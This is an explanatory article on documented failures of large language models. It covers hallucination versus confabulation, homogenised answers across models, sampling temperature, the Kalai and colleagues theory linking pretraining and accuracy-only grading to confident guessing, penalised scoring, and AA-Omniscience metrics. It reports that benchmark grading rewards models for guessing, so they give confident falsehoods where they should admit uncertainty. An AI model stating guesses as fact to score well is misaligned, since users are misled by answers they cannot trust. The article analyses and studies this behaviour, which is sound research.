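# Hallucination, sameness of style and other documented failures of large language models

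## What counts as a reliable failure of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The best models can now write software and prove theorems, but they still fail in some well-documented ways. One is hallucination, in which a model presents as fact a statement that is false or that its source documents do not support. Another is homogenisation, in which a model tends to give the same answer each time to a question that has many good ones, and competing models tend to give that answer too. Checking a single answer against the facts can reveal a hallucination, but detecting homogenisation requires comparing many answers.

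Chance affects every answer a model gives, so telling a reliable failure from a random error takes some knowledge of how the model generates text.

### Sampling and temperature

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token.

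There are several ways to pick the next token. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates them with the unfinished sentence "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) gives "the capital of France". Sampling from the whole distribution can give "accordion Tuesday gravel", because thousands of very unlikely tokens together have some probability. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, such as 90%, and gives "known for its stunning architecture".

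A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $s(w)$ is the score of token $w$ and $T$ the temperature, then

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

At a temperature of $T = 1$, the model uses the distribution it learned. Suppose that distribution gives "oak" a probability of 80% and "maple" 20%, which is odds of four to one. Halving the temperature squares the odds to sixteen to one, raising oak to 94%. Doubling it from 1 instead takes the square root of the odds, giving two to one and lowering oak to 67%. As $T$ approaches zero, oak's probability approaches 100%. Maple never becomes more likely than oak, because temperature stretches or shrinks the gaps between scores without changing their order.

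Raising the temperature within the allowed range barely helps when the gaps between a model's scores for different options are large. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a chat model answered "heads" in about 85% of 200 simulated coin tosses at temperature 1. In another test, the prompt specified that two of five options should come up 40% and 30% of the time. The gap between the model's two top scores exceeded 16, or odds of nearly nine million to one. Recovering the requested ratio would have required a temperature of about 56, but the interface allowed at most 2.

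A temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer twice. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download) 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 matched only after the lab changed the low-level code so that results no longer depended on how the server grouped requests. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, also lists silent model updates and numerical rounding as causes, and recommends treating outputs as draws from a distribution instead of fixed measurements. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, sent the same short questions to 105 models through a commercial service and found that requesting temperature zero did not change the variation in answers for 47 of them.

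### The stages of training

The probabilities come from training, which usually runs in four stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nothing in this process marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model receives only positive examples of fluent language. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

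In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model to imitate example conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully. The model learns the format and manner of an assistant.

Preference training then pushes the model towards answers that people like better. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses the comparisons without a separate scoring model. Both methods depend on people's judgements of which answer is better, and raters can prefer a confident answer to a correct one, or a familiar answer to an unusual one.

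The fourth stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, software checks them, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. This signal depends little on taste, but it is available only where software can check the result, which rules out tasks like writing a poem.

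Everything after pretraining is called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, capability gains come increasingly from post-training. In practice, developers mix and repeat the training stages, and most companies publish little about how they do it. A few open projects, including OLMo 3, release a copy of the model after each stage, so outsiders can ask every copy the same question and see after which stage a failure first appears.

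### Hallucination and confabulation

The word "hallucination" covers errors against two different standards. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, trace the older use to systems that summarised or translated a text, where it meant output unfaithful to the source. With chatbots that answer from memory, it came to mean output that is false about the world. An output can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a company report puts sales growth at 8% and a model's summary gives 12%. The summary is unfaithful to the report, even if 8% is a misprint and 12% is correct. A summary that repeated the misprint would be faithful but false. A hallucination figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which standard the testers applied.

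It also matters how researchers scored answers of "I don't know", since a model that declines to answer has asserted nothing false. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 lead authors who had published papers on hallucination. Of these, 23 thought the field should distinguish confident errors from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

A further distinction concerns what happens when someone asks again. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of their own number, and got three different titles, all wrong. His birthday produced three different wrong dates. An arbitrary error of this kind is a confabulation: the model fills a gap with something plausible, and the filling changes from one draw to the next. A systematic error stays put. A model that has absorbed a common misconception from its training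 text will repeat the same false answer however often one asks. Repeated questioning can expose a confabulation, because the answers disagree, while a systematic error passes that check perfectly. (Why models guess at all is a separate matter, and has much to do with how developers train and grade them.)

Some researchers would use "confabulation" for the whole phenomenon. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to a medical journal, objects that "hallucination" places the error in perception. A person who hallucinates senses something that is not there, but a language model answering from memory is not perceiving anything. In medicine, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intending to deceive, which is closer to what a model does when it invents a dissertation title. Clinicians have also objected to the connotations of "hallucination". In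 an exchange reported by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, one agreed that the word is stigmatising and "should be abandoned". These are reasonable points, but "confabulation" is also borrowed from human psychology, and it fits poorly when a model misreports a document in its input. "Hallucination" remains the standard general term.

"Confabulation" also has a second technical sense in the literature. Kim and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that no rewording of the question corrects, and call the rest "semantic illusions". They took that name from a human lapse. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people say "two", though they know it was Noah. If no rewording ever brought out Kalai's real birthday, the three wrong dates would be a confabulation in both senses. A misconception that persists through every rewording would be a confabulation only in the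 sense Kim and colleagues use.

### Homogenisation at three levels

Suppose someone asks a chatbot a hundred times to name a tree, each time in a fresh conversation, and it answers "oak" 95 times, "maple" four times and "birch" once. Each answer is correct on its own. But if a hundred novelists had each asked for a tree to use in a scene, 95 of them would have ended up with an oak. The failure is the lack of variety, which can only be found by comparing many answers.

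Parikh asked 105 models to name a tree, eight times each, and oak made up 95% of all the answers. People favour oak too, but much less. In an older study that asked American students to list trees, 31% put oak first. The human rate is a more useful baseline than an even spread across species, which nobody expects from people or models. Sameness is a fault only when a question has many acceptable answers, so it isn't one when every model names the same capital of France.

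Homogenisation can occur at three levels, and evidence for one does not establish the others. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) distinguish the first two in *Artificial Hivemind*. Within-model repetition means that one model gives similar answers each time it gets the same open question. Between-model similarity means that different models, often from rival companies, give similar answers to that question. A model can show the first without the second. In Parikh's data, Claude Fable 5 named mango as its fruit in all eight runs, while most other models said apple. Conversely, several models can each vary their answers from run to run but all choose from the same few. Between-model similarity is harder for a user to escape, because switching to another assistant does not help.

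The third level is sameness among people. If millions of users take ideas and phrasing from a few similar models, their own writing, and perhaps their thinking, may grow more alike. Jiang and colleagues give this as a main reason for studying the other two levels. But showing it requires separate evidence from what people write and think. Users may edit or ignore a model's output, so identical outputs from two chatbots do not prove that anyone's essay has changed.

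### From a screenshot to a reliable failure

Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from screenshots. A screenshot shows one of many answers the model could have given to the same question, usually with no record of the model version, the settings or the system prompt (hidden instructions that the chatbot's operator places before the question). Screenshots are also selected for mistakes. If a model gets a question wrong once in a thousand tries and 5,000 people ask it, about five of them will see the mistake, and their screenshots are the ones that circulate.

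A failure of a language model is reliable if it meets three criteria. First, it recurs under stated conditions, meaning a named model, a known prompt, known settings and a reported number of runs. Second, it still occurs when the prompt is reworded. Third, it appears in several models, preferably from different developers. A failure found in only one product may be worth fixing, but it is weak evidence about language models in general.

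Whether a model fails a question can depend on its system prompt, which the user may never see. A well-known example began early in 2026, when a post on the social network Mastodon asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Chatbots recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) tested the question on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance raised to 100 metres and 20 runs for each of several prompts. Without instructions to reason in a structured way, the model still defaulted to walking. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested Sonnet 4.6. With only a short reasoning template as its system prompt, the model answered correctly 20 times out of 20. With the same template inside two longer prompts of the sort used in commercial products, it scored six out of 20 and zero out of 20.

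The number of runs also matters. After 20 correct answers in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the follow-up, the best condition produced no errors in 100 runs, which lowers that limit to about 3%.

Other researchers then tested more models. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive", and six favoured walking at 100 metres. This preference weakened gradually as the distance grew, and in at least one model it did so in nearly the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible. That suggests a systematic error in which distance determined the answer despite the need to bring the car. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions on the same principle, each hiding an impossible premise behind irrelevant numbers.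 The best of their 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the 12 did so less than 30% of the time.

The failure is reliable for the models of early and mid-2026, but not necessarily common. Wu and colleagues kept rewriting their questions and selected those that a strong model got wrong, so their percentages show that the weakness exists but not how often an ordinary user would run into it.

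Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, that research in the field typically moves from a striking example to a systematic study. They also distinguish outright failure from unstable performance, in which a model seems competent until a small change in the question makes it fail. Such instability can also be reliable, but a tester will find it only by varying the wording. Kim and colleagues varied the wording of factual questions for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Of the questions the models first got wrong, they answered 62% correctly under at least one of about ten alternative conditions, mostly paraphrases. A tester who used only the original wording would have attributed those errors to missing knowledge.

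If a failure must recur to count as reliable, confabulation qualifies when the model's answers are repeatedly false, even if they differ. A model that gives a different wrong birthday on each of 50 attempts fails every time, although the dates are arbitrary. Homogenisation can be observed only through repeated sampling.

Results of this kind also need a date, because a failure that is entirely reliable in the models researchers tested can be absent from the ones people use a year later. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models, keeping each set-up the same, and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared.

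## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

The most fully developed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to produce plausible text even where it has no facts to draw on, and that most of the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, then all at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published this account in September 2025, in the paper that includes the birthday and dissertation examples above. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a version revised for the journal *Nature*, with an added experiment.

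In the opening example of the paper's revised version, three chatbots were asked in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude named an investment fund whose initials are not PGGB. None of them said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

### Judging a statement and generating one

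Some hallucinations come from false statements in the training text, which a model can repeat. To show that these are not the only cause, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) assumes that the training text contains no errors and asks whether a model would still generate some. It answers by comparing the task of generating a true statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is true, which it calls Is-It-Valid.

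Picture the judging task as sorting a pile of statements. Half the pile consists of true statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text. The other half consists of plausible falsehoods, each as likely as any other. A language model can do the sorting because it assigns a probability to any text. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise to reject it. The theorem connects mistakes in the sorting to the falsehoods that the same model generates:

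$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}| \;-\; \delta$$

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a false text.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly.
- $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but erroneous ones. The bars count their members.
- $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of texts the model accepts, $\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})$ is the total probability the model gives them, and $p(\mathcal{A})$ is their total probability in the training distribution.

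Apart from the last two terms, then, a model generates falsehoods at least twice as often as it missorts statements.

The factor of two arises because falsehoods make up only half of the pile, so each one accounts for $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the total. If the model wrongly accepts a falsehood, it must have given it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice that share. The model can also wrongly reject true statements. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the pile. If $\delta$ is zero, the model also puts 30% of its own probability on texts below the threshold. The true statements among these texts can hold very little of that 30%, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Nearly all of it must therefore fall on falsehoods, which is about twice the 15% of the pile that the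 model wrongly rejected.

Birthdays are the theorem's most severe case. Suppose a model must state the birthday of someone who never appears in its training text. There is one true date and 364 false ones. The model has no information about which is true, so it gives every date the same probability, just below the threshold. Used as a classifier, it therefore rejects every statement and is wrong about the half that are true, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. Because it accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate of $1 - 1/364$, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

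The first correction term, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, is small when there are many more erroneous texts than valid ones. The second, $\delta$, measures departure from a weak form of calibration. It is zero when the model gives the texts it accepts the same total probability as the training distribution does.

A model can avoid errors if $\delta$ grows. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the inequality on a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. This model never hallucinates, but it rejects almost every true statement in the pile. It puts all its probability on a sentence that is rare in the training text, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the inequality still holds.

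Pretraining pushes a model away from that solution. If a model gave its high-probability texts too much or too little weight overall, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, and training would tend to make that adjustment. For a small rescaling, the possible improvement is proportional to $\delta$. A base model should therefore end up with a small $\delta$. As evidence, the 2025 paper reprints measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

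The reduction is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell correct spelling from incorrect, and base models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no improvement in the model will let it work out one that is missing from the data. Errors also arise when a pattern exists but the model represents it badly. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model reads tokens several letters long, which makes counting letters harder. A better model can remove errors of this kind. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

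### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, the theory gives a number called the singleton rate, which one could in principle compute from the training text. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of training statements of that kind.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million are about well-known people, whose birthdays are each stated many times. The other 20 million are about people whose birthdays are each stated only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is therefore 20%.

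A model may well memorise those 20 million dates, but their number indicates how many other people the text leaves out. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be new from the share of items that have appeared only once so far. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen just once, about one in five of the next sightings should be of a new species. Likewise, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people missing from the training text. A calibrated base model generates statements about such people in roughly that proportion, and has to make up the dates.

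The full theorem for arbitrary facts includes some allowances:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{K} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training statements, and $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question (364 for birthdays). The inequality holds with probability at least 99%. In the example, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a model with $\delta = 0$ would err at least 18% of the time. With only 1,000 statements, the third term would exceed 2 and the inequality would give no useful bound. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, so the theorem predicts no minimum error for them, and models do rarely get them wrong.

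Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns (2025) tested it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They started with very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 film records containing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate (here the share of all generated records that were false) rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate rose more slowly than the share of these facts because calibration also worsened, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration.

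Miao and Kearns then made models worse calibrated on purpose. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made a model overconfident about facts it had seen, which left less probability for invented ones. Hallucination fell by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the drop was significant in six of eight configurations. These experiments support the mechanism, but the language models in them learned synthetic facts during fine-tuning. Nobody has published both the singleton rate of a commercial chatbot's pretraining text and the chatbot's error rate, so the theory's numerical prediction remains untested for such systems.

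### Why guessing survives post-training

The theorem applies directly to base models. Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" wherever a base model would invent something. This has only partly happened, and the second half of the account addresses why.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. Suppose a model's best guess has a probability $q$ of being right. Guessing earns $q$ points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. A model that guesses at 3,650 birthdays it does not know will get about ten right. It loses no points for the other 3,640 or so, which are false, and finishes about ten points ahead of a model that abstains.

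Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge rate answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. The judge is instructed to give 3 or 4 to an answer that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" can score lower than an answer that is partly made up.

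Scoring models on accuracy alone can distort their ranking, as a comparison of two OpenAI models shows. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it ranks higher on accuracy alone. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% of the questions and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, which shows that its lower score in the first test came from abstaining rather than knowing less.

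This is good evidence that the usual grading favours guessing. The claim that this grading causes finished models to hallucinate rests more on argument. Developers choose data, training methods and model versions partly by their benchmark scores, and a change that replaces wrong answers with abstentions can make a model look worse. Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive more directly if it rewards only correct answers. But Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two grading schemes and compare the results, which would be the most direct test.

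### Charging for errors

The authors' remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. For a model whose answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only above the stated threshold. The deduction is one point at $t = 0.5$, three at $t = 0.75$ and nine at $t = 0.9$. (The 2025 paper gives two points for $t = 0.75$, which is a slip, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure.) These are the expected scores for answering at three levels of confidence:

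| Chance of being right | $t = 0.5$ (error costs 1) | $t = 0.75$ (error costs 3) | $t = 0.9$ (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer under the first two schemes and abstain under the third. Setting $t$ to zero removes the penalty and restores ordinary grading.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several school and university entrance exams have used. The new proposals are to state the penalty in the question, which is called an open rubric, and to do this in mainstream benchmarks instead of building separate tests for hallucination. A model can't know how cautious to be if nobody tells it the penalty. If the question states it, the same model can guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

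Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 under ordinary grading and with a stated penalty of one point per error. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The safeguard made every model more reliable by reducing errors, but it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% and Gemini's from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Under the penalty, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models improved as well.

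However, stating the rule was not enough by itself. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models without the safeguard had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering. They mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. A threshold works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right, and these models overestimated it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines the internals of smaller models to explain why they answer instead of abstaining.

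### The argument that hallucination is inevitable

Several papers argue that no training method or grading scheme can eliminate hallucination, because it follows from the limits of computation. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues this using diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor devised to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

The proof begins by listing every possible model, which can be done in principle because each model is a computer program and each program is a finite string of symbols. It then lists every possible question and defines an imaginary world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is wrong about at least one question in this world. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers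 of all the models listed up to that point, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and concludes that size and training cannot remove the problem.

OpenAI's researchers reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that never hallucinates: it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and says "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala, presenting the OpenAI work in December 2025, said that nothing in principle prevents post-training from reducing hallucination to zero.

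Both sides can be right, because they define hallucination differently. The diagonal argument treats any failure to give the correct answer as a hallucination. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) makes this explicit with the request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating." No model can comply, and the paper counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task. But a model that refuses has not said anything false. If hallucination means presenting a false statement as fact, the proof shows only that no model can answer every question correctly, which is a less worrying conclusion.

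The proof also reveals little about how often models make errors. Infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a million, but only one in every million is. Errors on infinitely many questions could be just as rare among the questions people ask. The title of another paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), states this position. Some of the practical advice that people draw from the proof doesn't follow from it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the theorem as a reason to rely on outside aids such as document search. But a model with a search tool and a fixed set of documents is still a computer program, so the proof applies to it too.

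A program that can answer only a fixed list of questions and some arithmetic can avoid hallucination, but it is of little use. A model that abstained whenever it had the slightest doubt would not be much better. Other theoretical work that the 2025 paper cites, by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, finds that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. So a developer may be able to eliminate hallucination, but the model would probably answer fewer questions or write with less variety.

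### Errors on well-documented facts

The singleton rate predicts errors on obscure facts but does not explain why models invent references to books and articles, which have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the singleton rate for publications should be low, because publications usually appear in many places, including authors' web pages, CVs and the reference lists of later work. They suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

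This is plausible, and the theory accounts for it formally. If even the best possible model of a given type would be bad at separating valid statements from invalid ones, every model of that type must generate errors. The theory's example is an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of". It therefore makes the same prediction for both sentences, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", and across the two it must be wrong at least half the time. Nobody knows how to calculate the equivalent limit for a modern model. Until someone does, "poor model" can only describe errors that have already happened, whereas the singleton rate can be used to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

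Models make some errors even when they have the relevant knowledge. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, rewording a question often brought out the right answer. The theorem covers such errors, since it counts every false output, but it does not explain why the wording matters.

The confident tone needs a separate explanation, because the theorem ignores degrees of uncertainty and treats a hesitant falsehood and an emphatic one as the same error. Grading explains part of the tone. A test that asks for a date gives credit for "September 30" but not for "sometime in autumn", so a model has a better chance of scoring if it gives a specific answer. But "probably September 30" would earn the same point, so grading doesn't explain why the model sounds sure of that answer. Preference training is a more likely cause, because human raters can favour answers that sound confident.

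### Penalised grading in 2026

At least one major laboratory now subtracts points for wrong answers in some of its published results. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 as the source of a "net score" that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This is the same as setting $t$ to 0.5. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, the net score was also the key metric in that model's three tests of factual hallucination.

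This is narrower than what Kalai and colleagues propose. They want penalties in the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, such as the programming test SWE-bench, and want each question to state the penalty. They consider a fixed threshold of 50% better than none but wrong for many uses, because a mistake about a lift's capacity matters more than one about an acronym. In April 2026 they still described most popular benchmarks as favouring guesses, although they had consulted the leaderboards in June 2025.

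Even if more tests stated a penalty for wrong answers, a model that is careful when told the penalty might still guess when it isn't told. People who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want the model to be before it answers, and the paper acknowledges that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use for this reason.

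## How often do models make things up when they answer from memory?

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of hard factual questions from a company that benchmarks language models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly. It has no search tool and no documents to consult. Some models state fewer falsehoods because they decline far more questions, while others guess at almost everything. Which of them looks most reliable depends largely on how the testers count the questions a model declines. (Tests that allow web search, such as HalluHard, bring in a different problem, which is whether the sources support the answer.)

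### How testers write and grade the questions

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, set the pattern for short factual tests. People wrote the questions, and OpenAI kept one only if a second person independently gave the same answer. A language model then graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The questions were hard for the models of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 71% in tests by Kalai and colleagues, so there is now less room for scores to separate strong models.

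AA-Omniscience is harder and covers subjects in which people use language models at work. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The company had GPT-5, rather than hired writers, draw the questions from authoritative publications and revise or remove the faulty ones. One draft question, about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, had many correct answers, so GPT-5 narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a detail about one source rather than knowledge of the subject.

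The company also tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. The scores therefore measure performance near the limits of a model's knowledge and are a poor guide to how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use, where many questions are much easier.

The instructions tell the model to give only the answer, and to say when it doesn't know, because that is better than being wrong. A second model compares the response with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grader records the question as not attempted.

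Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The three main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score, called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and deducts one point per error, like the net score in Anthropic's system cards. Only three of the 36 models in the first round of tests scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty.

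### How the denominator changes the ranking

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to find the right one. Its denominator excludes correct answers, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are false. The table compares three imaginary models, each asked 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered | Net score |
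|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | – | 0 |
| Model B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 12/60 = 20% | 12% | 23% | +28 |
| Model C | 90 | 9 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% | 9% | 9% | +81 |

Model C answers far more questions correctly than model B and gives fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is more than four times as high because it guesses at nine of the ten questions it can't answer. Model A has a perfect hallucination rate but is useless. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong. The hallucination rate is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model declines questions it can't answer.

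In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model similar to model A, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. It has about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that knows very little can still achieve such a rate if it declines the questions it can't answer.

The hallucination rate can also exaggerate a change between two versions of a strong model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, against 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24% of all questions, and the extra right answers offset them, so the net score stayed level.

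The denominator can even cause a model to lose points in the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, for answering one more question correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that index, and another 5% comes from one minus the hallucination rate. A model that gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines nine earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucination, or 10.04 in total. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 to 12/20, and its total falls to 10.00. The loss is tiny, and it can affect only models that get more than half the questions right. No model did so when the test first appeared, but the leading ones do now.

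### Results from November 2025 to late 2026

Frequent guessing kept scores low in the first round of tests. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave a false answer to about half of all questions. Claude Opus 4.1 was slightly less accurate but guessed less often and had the best net score, 4.8. The top model varied by subject, with Claude Opus 4.1 leading in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

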